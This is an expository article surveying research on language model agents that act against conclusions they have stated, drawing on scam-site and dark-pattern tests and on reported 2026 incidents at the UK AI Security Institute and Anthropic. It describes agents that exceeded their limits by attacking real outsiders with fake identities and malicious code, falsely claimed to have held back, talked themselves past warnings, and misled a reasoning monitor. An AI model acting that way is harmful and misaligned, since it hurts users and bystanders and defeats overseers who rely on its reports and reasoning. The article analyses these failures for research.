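# Why language model agents act against conclusions they have already stated

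## What counts as acting against a stated conclusion

A language model agent is a program that carries out tasks by letting a language model choose actions, such as clicking on a web page, running a command or making a payment. Most such agents write a few lines of reasoning before they act, and their supervisors read those lines to learn what the agent is about to do. Sometimes the action contradicts the reasoning, as when an agent writes that a website is a scam and then enters the card number, or writes that a plan is wrong and then carries it out. Philosophers have long discussed the human version of this as weakness of will, and psychologists have described it as a contest between fast and slow thinking. Machine learning researchers look for causes in how people build and train the models. All of them need a settled definition of what they want to explain, but the research papers do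 not share one, and papers with very similar titles count quite different events.

### How an agent works

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model and a harness, the ordinary code around the model. The harness gives the model a text, called the prompt, that contains the user's request, a record of what has happened so far and the latest observation, such as a web page or the output of a command. The model writes a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) and then an action in a format the harness can read. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends. Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function from prompt to answer, *f*(*p*) → *a*. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it has no access to anything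 the harness leaves out of the next prompt.

Within a single call the text grows one word or word-piece at a time. At each point the model computes a probability for every possible continuation, given everything before it, and the program draws one. Actions come about in the same way as reasoning does. The model's tendency to choose each possible action, given everything in its context, is its policy. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, study agents that operate mobile phones, and they treat trace and action as one joint draw from a distribution that depends on the instruction *I*, the history *H* and the current screenshot *o*. Because the trace *c* comes before the action *a*, the probability splits into two factors:

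P(*c*, *a* | *I*, *H*, *o*) = P(*c* | *I*, *H*, *o*) × P(*a* | *c*, *I*, *H*, *o*)

In the right-hand factor, the action depends on the trace, the instruction, the history and the screen. The trace can therefore change the probability of an action, but nothing in the formula sets the probability of a contradictory action to zero. Suppose an agent would press "Pay" with probability 0.95 if it wrote nothing, and writing a warning lowers that to 0.20. The agent would still pay in about one run out of five.

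Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured this kind of influence in a small text-based maze where the model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key and pass a locked door. They cut off the model's reasoning partway, added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct, and forced it to choose. The analysis covers the 201 cases in which the suggested move differed from the one the model had originally made. When the model gave its original move a probability below 0.7, it always chose the suggested move instead. When that probability was 0.95 or more, it chose the suggested move in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. A single sentence can therefore strongly influence the choice, though a strong enough preference can still prevail. Because the researchers wrote the sentence, these figures show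 how text affects a choice, not how often agents act against their own conclusions.

### Five conditions

A strict case of acting against a stated conclusion meets five conditions:

1. The agent stated the conclusion itself, during the task and before the action.
2. The statement was in its context when it acted.
3. It had not withdrawn the conclusion.
4. The action conflicts with the conclusion.
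5. An action compatible with the conclusion was available.

The conclusion does not have to be true. An agent that says a shop is a scam and then buys from it has acted against its stated conclusion, even if the shop is honest.

In an invented example, a user asks a shopping agent to buy a kettle with a saved card. The basket page shows the kettle at $35 and a protection plan at $12. The agent writes, "I did not add the protection plan. It has to come out before I pay." Its next action is to click "Pay now". This meets all five conditions: the agent wrote the judgment itself, the judgment was in its context just before the click, the agent did not retract it, the agent paid for the plan it had said must come out, and the same page had a "Remove" button.

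If the agent writes only "Basket ready, going to checkout" and pays, without first stating a conclusion against paying, it has made an oversight, even if the same model would have objected when asked. The case also doesn't count if someone else supplies the relevant fact. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave agents a small file system in which they could move unlocked files but had to leave locked ones alone. In one test, they switched reasoning off and placed a correct table of every file's lock status directly before the command. Even so, 32 of Qwen3-8B's 101 attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. The model failed to use correct information, but it did not act against a stated conclusion because it had not reached one.

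Suppose instead that the agent writes its warning in its reasoning on the basket page and reaches the payment button two pages later. Whether the warning is still in the context depends on the harness. Mouseli and Moayedi note that the standard prompt format for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 deletes earlier reasoning and keeps only the reply that followed it. An agent that pays under this format no longer has access to its warning, so this is a case of forgetting caused by the format. In sixteen-turn runs, Qwen3-8B broke the lock rule in 4.8% of its attempts under the standard format, and in 1.7% when the researchers kept all earlier reasoning. Anyone who reads the full log afterwards can easily find a contradiction that was never in the context of any single call to the model.

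An agent that withdraws a conclusion before acting has changed its mind. If it adds "The plan is free this week, so it can stay", then paying is consistent with its latest view, whether or not that view is right. Such changes are normal. When Okcu and colleagues forced a choice at many points along each trace, the preferred move switched 6.0 times on average before it settled, so comparing an early sentence with the final action will produce many false contradictions. Events can also overturn a conclusion without the agent saying so. If the page reloads and the plan has vanished, the old warning no longer applies, and a fair count should treat it as withdrawn. Relying on an outdated note is a separate failure. Mouseli and Moayedi took histories in which an agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced an event that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the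 newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the notes were deleted.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply, because someone has to decide what a piece of free text commits the agent to. If the agent had written only "There is a protection plan in the basket", that would have been an observation, and paying would not have contradicted it. Dong and colleagues use a second model to make this decision. It reads the trace and the screen and predicts the action that the trace implies. To test this model, they had two people label each of 1,800 sampled steps and kept only the steps on which both reached the same definite verdict. They call it an "execution gap" when the trace implies the correct action but the agent takes a wrong one.

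That category is close to the strict definition, but it includes agents that name the right button and tap beside it, which is an error of aim, and it excludes agents that act against a mistaken conclusion. Some of these excluded agents fall under what the same researchers call the "reasoning gap", where the action is right although the reasoning pointed to a different one. They still meet the five conditions for acting against a conclusion, even though the action happened to be right. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the strict definition with "Action Mismatch", a category for actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning. It separates these from badly formed tool calls and from errors caused by missing, misleading or overlooked information. However, the judge is again a language model, and it also assesses whether the action advances the task,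 which is a different question from whether the action fits the stated conclusion.

If a harness accepts no action except "Pay now", an agent that has concluded it should not pay is forced to act against that conclusion, so the payment is weak evidence about its policy. Real cases are probably uncommon, since most agents can at least stop and ask the user.

### Written conclusions, asked judgments and decoded beliefs

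Only a written conclusion can meet the first condition. Studies of agents that "know" better often rely on other evidence. Researchers use the broad term "knowing-doing gap" for all cases where an agent has a correct judgment in some form but does not act on it.

A written conclusion is a judgment the agent states during the task, before the action that contradicts it. The order matters because the conclusion was already in the context when the program sampled the action, so it could have changed that action. Its presence doesn't show that the computation behind the action used it, however. Whether it did is a question of faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the action.

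An asked judgment is one that the same model gives when questioned about the situation outside the task. *ScamWorld* (2026), a test environment of imitation websites, sets agents to work on fraudulent sites and separately asks them to assess such sites. Across six models, the scam deceived the agent in 11% to 35% of task runs. A correct assessment shows that the model can recognise the fraud when asked, but not that it did so during the purchase, and the question itself hints at what to look for. The three cases in which Okcu and colleagues found a model walking into a wall that it correctly reported as blocked also involve asked judgments. The reports came from separate queries, so the agent had not written "this way is blocked" before it moved.

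Mouseli and Moayedi found direct evidence that a model's answers and actions can have different sources even when the preceding history is identical. They built pairs of histories that differed in the lock status of one file. They ran the model on one version and swapped in internal activity from the other, a few positions at a time, to see which positions affected the output. When the model answered a question about the lock, most of the effect came from the words of the question, at least in the middle layers. When it issued a command, the earlier history mattered far more. Their count of errors in runs without reasoning fits this result. Of the 112 forbidden commands that Qwen3-8B aimed at log files, 106 went to files whose last stated value was "locked" and had not changed since. When asked about such files, the same model is almost always right.

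Researchers can also decode a belief that the model never states. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to read one fact from the model's internal activity. In the maze, probes tested on states not used in training could tell whether the agent held the key with 100% accuracy before it reasoned and 89.5% after. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself, and that a model may carry information it does not use. Both risks seem to apply here. In the file system, a classifier that only counted words in the prompt recovered the locks nearly as well as probes did (77% against 79% balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B). In the maze, Okcu and colleagues could read from the model's activity how decided it was, but pushing that activity towards a chosen move produced the move in just 3.6% of cases, no better than a push in a random direction. They rightly add that other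 edits might have worked. Still, a probe alone is weak support for the claim that the model knew something.

### Failures that look similar

Ignorance is the easiest case to mistake for acting against a stated conclusion, because a log shows what the agent received but not what it took in. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks that an agent should decline or ask about, including some where the reason to stop appears only midway, in the result of a tool call. The warning sign had already appeared in 74% of the failures on those midway tasks and never appeared in 23%. The researchers conclude that the problem is mostly compliance rather than awareness.

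The numbers don't fully support that reading, because a sign can appear in a tool result without the agent recognising it. In one of the paper's tasks, location records put a user at two places about seven kilometres apart within ten minutes, which is impossible on foot, and no model tested raised the problem. Under the counting rule, those agents had "observed" the sign, though they had drawn no conclusion from it. The 74% therefore includes both strict cases and cases where the agent simply missed the sign, and nobody has measured how many there are of each.

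A considered trade-off can look like defiance if only half of it is quoted. The shopping agent might write that the plan should be removed, but that the kettle's price rises in two minutes and the plan can be cancelled free of charge tomorrow, so it will pay now. When it pays, it is following its overall verdict. Cases are harder to classify when the reason is weak. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 opening a file marked as embargoed jury material, stating that it was confidential, and then saying it would "just do an internal-style brief analysis" before reproducing the protected content. They call this half-acknowledgment. Whether it meets the third condition depends on whether that remark answers the objection or avoids it. The sensible rule is to count a reply as a revised verdict if it gives any reason that bears on the objection, however poor, but not if it only announces the next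 step. Under this rule the embargo case is borderline, as are many others.

An agent that deliberately deceives a user acts consistently with its own reasoning, but its message to the user is false. For example, it might write in its trace, "Leave the plan in and tell the user it is gone", and then do exactly that. It therefore matters whether a study compares the agent's action with the trace it wrote for itself or with the report it gave to someone else.

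Some agents raise an objection only after they have done the harm. In one of the *AgentAbstain* tasks, seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In a worse variant, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention, the agent carries out the critical action and then claims to have held back. This happened in 2.6% of all runs in which the agent should have abstained, but in about one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that change something in the environment. Neither is a strict case, because the agent had not stated a conclusion before it acted. But the agent continues to act, and anything it admits after one action is already a stated conclusion when it takes the next. A shopping agent that pays, writes that it must now cancel the protection plan, and then closes the page showing the "Cancel" button therefore meets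 all five conditions.

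## Agents that notice a scam or a trick and proceed

Fraudulent websites are convenient for testing whether agents act against their own conclusions, because the harmful action is a single event, such as a payment, that the website can log. *ScamWorld*, a thorough test of this kind published in November 2026, shows that agents often voice a doubt and then pay, although a doubt is weaker than a conclusion.

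### Rebuilt scam sites and six models

Real scam sites disappear quickly, and an agent tested on one could send real money to criminals. The researchers therefore gathered 88,009 web addresses from victim reports, official warnings and similar sources, recovered the pages that survived, and rebuilt 363 sites to run on their own computers. The sites cover 26 languages and include fake shops, investment schemes and jobs that demand a fee.

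Each task has a final action that completes the fraud, such as making a payment or submitting a password. Many real frauds become apparent only after that point, when the goods never arrive, which an agent couldn't be expected to foresee. The researchers made sure every site shows a key warning sign before the final action, such as a fee larger than the bonus it unlocks. About half of the original sites already had this sign, at least in part. The researchers added signs to the rest, basing them on documented frauds, so some of the warnings are probably plainer than those a shopper would meet.

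The agent starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a rental. At each step it receives a screenshot, the web address and a list of the page's text and controls. It can click, type, scroll, open another address or end the run with a message to the user. A run counts as "deceived" if the agent takes the final action, whatever it writes, and as "detected" if it holds back and warns the user. In a separate experiment, the researchers instead asked the agent to explore the site and judge whether it was legitimate or a scam. They also ran both experiments on 53 legitimate sites to expose any agent that distrusts every site.

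| Model | Took the final action on scam tasks | Recognised the scam when asked | Completed the task on legitimate sites | Called a legitimate site a scam when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 94% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 96% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 100% | 6% |

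The agents completed almost every task on the legitimate sites, so the models that fell for few scams were not simply refusing to act. Models that recognised more scams when asked directly did not consistently avoid more of them during the task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% when asked but fell for about twice as many as Claude Haiku 5.5, which recognised the fewest. The failures were also concentrated on certain sites. No model fell for 186 of the 363, and all six fell for 13. The sites that fooled the most models look like ordinary shops or services taking an ordinary payment.

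Agents went ahead in 28% of runs on scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of runs on scams that asked for login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. When agents had raised a concern, they still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment runs (23%), compared with 3 of 360 runs (under 1%) involving credentials, cards or wallets. Agents had noticed something wrong in all of these runs, so noticing alone can't explain the difference. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the model, the language and the place where the warning sign appeared, but they don't treat it as proof of cause. A suspicious login form may prompt a stronger concern than an odd deposit does.

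### What a direct question shows

When asked outright, agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them during a task. The agents were answering a direct question, so these results do not show that they knew about the fraud when they paid, and the researchers warn against that inference. After the warning sign first appeared, the agent opened an "About", terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 deceived runs.

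An agent's reasons for calling a site a scam can also differ from the reasons to refuse to pay. When asked about a sample of 80 sites, the models cited a fake review, seal or similar prop on nearly every scam site, but explained how the site takes people's money on only 33% to 51% of them. Some of these props appear only on scam sites, so an agent can judge a rental site correctly without understanding its deposit terms.

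*SEAM* (2026) shows how much it matters when an agent is asked for a verdict. It tests agents on tasks where they can recognize the harm only by combining facts from different screens. In an invented example, an email mentions a guest's nut allergy, and several screens later the agent confirms an order for an almond cake. With extended reasoning off, models that were asked for a verdict answered "stop" on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks. They also answered "stop" on 38% to 44% of harmless versions of the same tasks, so much of the apparent recognition was general caution.

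The researchers also asked the agent for its verdict at the moment of confirmation. It answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the crucial fact about the person was on the current page, and in 2% to 14% when it had read that fact in an email several screens earlier. A model can therefore judge a task correctly in a separate interview but fail to do so when it is about to click.

### Concerns raised before the payment

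The text an agent writes during the task is better evidence. In 220 of the 492 *ScamWorld* runs in which the agent was deceived (45%), it mentioned a risk specific to the website before taking the final action.

In one of these runs, the agent is booking a rental, and the site asks for a $150 deposit through Zelle, a US service that sends money directly between bank accounts. The payee is a private owner, and according to the page the deposit does not count towards the rental, so the $150 pays for nothing. The agent questions sending a deposit to a private owner, then confirms the transfer, which the website's log records. It could have stopped and messaged the user instead. This may not be a strict case, because the first condition is that the agent had stated a conclusion, and questioning a payment is not the same as concluding that it should not be made.

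Other agents did not question what they saw. One noted that a site required 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles, and added "so I'll proceed". Another described an investment plan with a return of 8000% after 450 days and clicked "Continue". These agents wrote down everything a reader needs to spot the fraud but drew no conclusion from it, so they were not acting against a conclusion they had stated.

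The size of the group also depends on what counts as a concern. In a separate analysis, the researchers count 354 runs in which the agent expressed a concern and was still deceived. In most of them, the agent then cited the user's request as a reason to continue. An agent that gives such a reason has revised its verdict, however poorly, so it fails the third condition. The strict cases are some of these 354 runs, but nobody has counted them.

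In 164 of the 220 runs, the agent stated its concern in its reasoning trace but in none of the short messages it wrote alongside its actions. A supervisor who read only those messages would have seen what looked like an ordinary purchase. The concern may also have been missing from the agent's context when it paid. The harness kept the short messages in the agent's history, but if it dropped earlier reasoning, as the standard Qwen3 format does, a concern from a previous step would have been lost before payment. Deceived agents took a median of two actions between the first appearance of the warning sign and the payment, so a concern could have been raised and dropped in that interval.

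Suspicion of a test seems to explain little of why the agents paid. Agents that suspected one may have thought no money was at stake, and Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated about a test in 70% of its runs. However, leaving out every run with such speculation changed no model's deception rate by more than 8 percentage points. Telling three of the models that their payments were real and irreversible lowered deception by only 1 point, while a one-sentence warning about scams lowered it by 24 points.

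In some of the clearest individual cases, from *SEAM*, agents with reasoning switched on combined the facts from the two screens and still confirmed the harmful action. One wrote "This is a potential safety issue", confirmed, and reported success without telling the user about the problem. Not all agents show this pattern, as the two specialised computer-use agents in the study almost never wrote such a warning.

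In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents submit a user's data to a site after voicing suspicion of it. The researchers gave four models a user's payment card, social security number and password, and sent them to 91 scam sites. Their strictest prompt told the agent to stop before any submission and ask itself whether the site was safe. Under that prompt, agents that had flagged the site as suspicious in their reasoning still submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions, compared with 66.1% when they voiced no suspicion. A separate language model judged whether the agent had raised a suspicion.

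The researchers' term for the 30.2-point difference, "detection–action gap", is misleading. The difference shows how much less often agents submitted data when they were suspicious, which is a desirable result. The failure is that suspicious agents still submitted data 35.9% of the time. That figure may include sessions in which the agent became suspicious only after submitting the data, since a count by session can mix these with sessions in which the suspicion came first. Llama 4 Scout, for example, wrote the sentence in the paper's title after it had submitted the social security number and card details. But Roy and colleagues do describe transcripts in which the agent explains its suspicion, finds a reassurance such as the form's own claim to be secure, and then submits the data.

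These agents also gave away sensitive data far more often than those in *ScamWorld*. With no privacy guidance, critical data reached the attacker in 54.5% of sessions for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 93.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. The newer models in *ScamWorld* gave up credentials, card details or wallet access in 2% of runs. Better training may explain part of the difference, but some of Roy and colleagues' sites also contained instructions aimed at the agent, so comparing the two results does not measure progress between model generations.

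### Recognising and avoiding tricks in ordinary web design

Researchers found similar behavior earlier with dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item added to the basket. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a website for each of 16 such designs and tested six agents on them. They scored separately whether the agent avoided the trick and whether its reasoning showed awareness of it.

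Agents often avoided tricks by accident. No agent showed awareness of a trick on more than six of the 16 sites, yet all six agents avoided every trick that relied on urgency, shaming or a product's apparent popularity. GPT-4o got past an emotionally manipulative page by picking the first item with a reasonable price.

Some agents also noticed a trick but did not avoid it. On the site with a pre-ticked box for sharing personal information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted the tick and left it. In one trace, the agent explained that the box was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". On another site, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw a duplicate item in the basket and went to the checkout anyway. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely act on what they notice when the correction takes extra steps, because they put finishing the task first.

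That explanation is plausible, but the examples are weak evidence that agents override their own judgments. In its remark about the box, the agent does not object to sharing the data. It seems to have taken the tick to mean that the step was already complete. The duplicate item is closer to the kettle example, but Tang and colleagues do not report that the agent wrote that the item had to be removed.

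Twenty-two people tried the same 16 sites, each doing eight tasks alone and eight while supervising a recorded run of Operator, OpenAI's web agent. Working alone, 70% noticed and removed the extra item, which suggests that people check the result against what they wanted. Only 33% changed the pre-ticked default. Most of their mistakes came from skimming or from treating intrusive requests as normal, rather than from overruling their own objections. As supervisors, 80% avoided the default, although they reported noticing fewer tricks overall. Many stopped the run when the agent did something unexpected. These percentages are rough because only about eleven people did each task in each condition.

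An agent can avoid a trick in such tests because it is incompetent, not because it is cautious. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* that agents fell for a single trick 41% of the time on average, with rates from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. The agents that were best at their tasks tended to be the most susceptible. Recordings of weaker agents showed some of them getting stuck in loops or giving up before they reached the trick. The scoring covers only actions, so it doesn't show which agents noticed the trick.

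Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, also tested whether models recognize tricks. Their test has 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on archived real ones. On the generated sites, tricks steered four models running in the same simple harness in 71% to 79% of runs, compared with 31% for human participants. When the researchers removed the tricks, the same agents completed at least 99% of the tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed the models the same kind of pages and asked whether a trick was present. The models correctly identified one at some point in 63% to 73% of tasks.

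These two rates set a minimum for how often a model both recognises a trick and falls for it. If it recognises the trick in *r* per cent of tasks and falls for it in *d* per cent, it must do both in at least *r* + *d* − 100 per cent. For GPT-4o the minimum is 73 + 78.5 − 100 = 51.5%, and for the other three models it is about 39% or 40%. The calculation assumes that both experiments used the same tasks. Recognition was again measured by asking the model, with a prompt that told it to look for tricks.

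Cuvin and colleagues then told the agent which category of trick was on the site and how to avoid it, so the agent did not have to recognise the trick itself. On average, the share of runs in which the trick worked fell from 75% to 46%. Failure to recognise a trick therefore explains a good part of the problem, but far from all of it. The remaining failures do not count as agents acting against their own conclusions, because the researchers supplied the knowledge, although in some traces the agent also raised objections of its own.

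In one such run, the agent had to buy a vinyl cutter and saw a pop-up for a "HOT DEAL". It called the offer "a classic pressured sales tactic" and wrote that it needed to look for alternatives before clicking anything. Without looking for any, it then reasoned that the deal could save money and that it "might as well" add the machine to the cart. This agent changed its mind for a poor reason and then acted on its new view.

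Another agent, without that extra help, had to say whether it opposed *not* allowing the site to share personal data. It worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow" and wrote that it did not want to allow sharing, but then concluded that it should answer "yes". The action contradicts what the agent said it wanted but follows the last step of its reasoning, where the error occurred.

More reasoning did not reliably help agents resist tricks. When the researchers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning allowance from 256 to 16,384 tokens (words or word-pieces), the share of runs in which the trick worked rose from about 38% to 71%. Part of that rise may be due to the agent becoming more competent, since with the small allowance it completed only 16% of tasks and many runs probably ended before the trick could work. OpenAI's o3 showed almost no change between low and high reasoning effort.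 But one pair of runs shows how longer reasoning can undo a correct judgment. Asked to buy the best air fryer, Gemini 2.5 Flash saw a pop-up claiming that one air fryer was about to sell out forever. With 256 tokens, it dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose a different one. With the larger allowance, it closed the same pop-up but later took its slogan as a clue that the product was worthwhile, and bought it.

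## Agents that call an action harmful and take it

In the scam tests, the agent's own user bore the loss, but in July 2026 an agent attacked a stranger during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Researchers there later recreated the situation and found that the model's actions often didn't match its answers when they asked whether the attack would hurt anyone.

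### The July 2026 incident

AISI used capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well models can break into computer systems. In each exercise, an agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took forbidden actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 forbidden actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

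In the most serious run described in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a mistake in the task instructions put the intended route into the network off limits. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods, failed, and came to believe that a machine in the exercise fetched software from the public code-hosting site GitHub. It chose a project there whose maintainer had no connection with the test, submitted a change containing malicious code, and used fake identities to press for approval. The maintainer refused, but the agent kept pressing until it used up its text allowance. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

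Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and wrote that they were simulated parts of the exercise, so it does not appear to have acted against a stated conclusion. The incident does not show whether the agent would have stopped if its context had made clear that the people were real.

### Resuming the run or asking about it

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, produced a summary of the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change. They then replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones. Harnesses routinely use such summaries to replace the earlier text when a run grows too long for the model's context, and the agent continues from the summary.

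They then made as many as 16 further edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. Some gave circumstantial evidence, such as that the account was older than the exercise and that the agent had found it only through a chance keyword match. Others stated outright that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. One stated that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not reach the flag.

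The researchers used each edited summary in two ways. First, they let the agent continue for up to 50 turns while another model simulated the outside world's responses, so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether attacking would harm a real person. They resumed the run 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model. They counted a run as a continued attack if the agent completed, attempted or prepared a harmful action against the maintainer.

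The edits changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. With about four edits, it said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run with all 16.

The researchers then added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the agent to undo what it had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three concerning, but the other 22 are just as informative, because they show that a statement in the summary could make Mythos 5 change course. The facts about harm were already in the summary, but Mythos 5 changed course only after the researchers added an instruction that spelled out what to do in light of them.

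The summary itself may be part of the explanation. Even the edited version listed the attack among the next steps, so the agent resumed with both a plan and objections to it. In some runs, Mythos 5 noticed the contradiction and reasoned about it.

This experiment nearly meets the strict definition of acting against a stated conclusion. The summary reads like the agent's own notes, and the agent had it in context when it acted. But the researchers wrote the crucial sentences, and in the second branch the agent gave its judgments only when asked.

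### Other models, and what they write as they attack

Six of the seven models put through the same procedure frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The six were Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When models stopped, they typically did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

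Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader test of 100 invented scenarios, each starting after a series of failed attempts at a hacking exercise. The test measured how often models attacked an outsider when no one had prepared the attack for them.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
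| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two models with zeros at the bottom gave different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that such an attack was wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. GPT-5.5's zero is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable version would do. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low as well, because the model often filled its context before the scenario was over.

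Strict cases, in which an agent calls an action harmful and then takes it, would appear in the reasoning traces. In the recreated incident, 11% to 57% of attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm, depending on the model. In the broader test the share was higher, from 40% for Mythos 5 to 99% for GPT-6 Astra.

As in the scam tests, an agent that mentions harm has not necessarily concluded that the action is harmful. In one trace, Opus 5 wrote that it should weigh "the risk of harming real people" and listed the evidence for and against the project being part of the exercise. It investigated further, decided that the maintainer was simulated, and attacked. In another, Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was active in the discussion it planned to tamper with, and wrote that the whole thing was "presumably staged". Other agents accepted damage to bystanders as a side effect, or took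 a routine message telling them to continue as permission to attack. Most of these reasons are bad, but these cases still count as agents revising their verdicts.

### Reasoning that clears the way

Järviniemi and colleagues describe this pattern as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner shapes the argument to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue what it was doing. Their main evidence comes from the answers models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They listed 15 arguments they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared.

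Mythos 5's most common argument that the environment was fake, used 90% of the time, relied on a file in the maintainer's project with instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI character planted by the testers, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Mythos 5 also argued that a proper exercise would never let an agent attack a stranger, so the target must be part of the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that the designers intended the agent to attack the target. In some answers, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a fake environment, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

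Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company did, so a simple lack of ability does not explain them.

The one-sidedness of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the maintainer was real, bad arguments were more likely to favour the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Hacking exercises also usually are simulated, so a model could lean towards that answer out of habit, even if it were not convenient. A sharper test would use a task that the agent is allowed to continue only if its target is real, to see whether the errors then favour the conclusion that the target is real.

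Habit does not explain how the answers changed during a run. In 25 runs with all 16 edits in place, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer Mythos 5 had been attacking, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, and the more invalid arguments it gave. Nothing it had learned in the meantime justified the shift. Another model, asked to assess only the new evidence, found that it counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, for a link in one, and neither way in six.

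This result also complicates the main finding, because Mythos 5 gave the answers at the start of the resumed run and carried out the attack over the turns that followed. If its judgment drifted towards "simulated" during those turns, then by the time it took a given action, it may no longer have disagreed with it. Part of the gap between its answers and its actions would then come from a change of mind, made for bad reasons, rather than from acting against a view it still held.

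A supervisor reading an agent's reasoning trace can find a warning that the agent stated and then overrode, but is less likely to notice a problem if the agent argued the warning away, because the trace then matches its actions. Anthropic tested this on the record of another Mythos 5 incident. Monitoring software that reads the model's reasoning missed the attack because the reasoning led the software to treat the environment as simulated.

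### Anthropic's assessments and the role of momentum

Anthropic published an assessment of that other incident in September 2026. Mythos 5 was again doing a hacking exercise. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July, the company had explained such attacks by saying that its models believed the targets were simulated. In the September assessment, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on what the model wrote.

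One passage in the transcript comes as close to a strict case as anything in either incident. Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on the real world and not acceptable. In the same stretch of reasoning, it then said it was fairly confident that the internet it was using was simulated, and it continued with the plan.

To check whether the model could have read the evidence better, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action without the history of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs came from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly treated only 1% of them as coming from real systems.

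The company then went back to the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added signs that the connection was real. The agent wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one continuation, it wrote that the site looked real "or a very complete simulation", and then "proceeding regardless".

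An explicit statement worked much better. When Anthropic inserted one line saying that the server was live on the public internet, the agent stopped uploading by its original route in every continuation, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated place to upload instead. By contrast, AISI found that even blunt statements about real people had no effect on the attack rate, possibly because of where the statements were placed. Anthropic put its line in the latest output, right before the agent's next action, while AISI edited a long summary, and the agent took dozens of steps after reading it.

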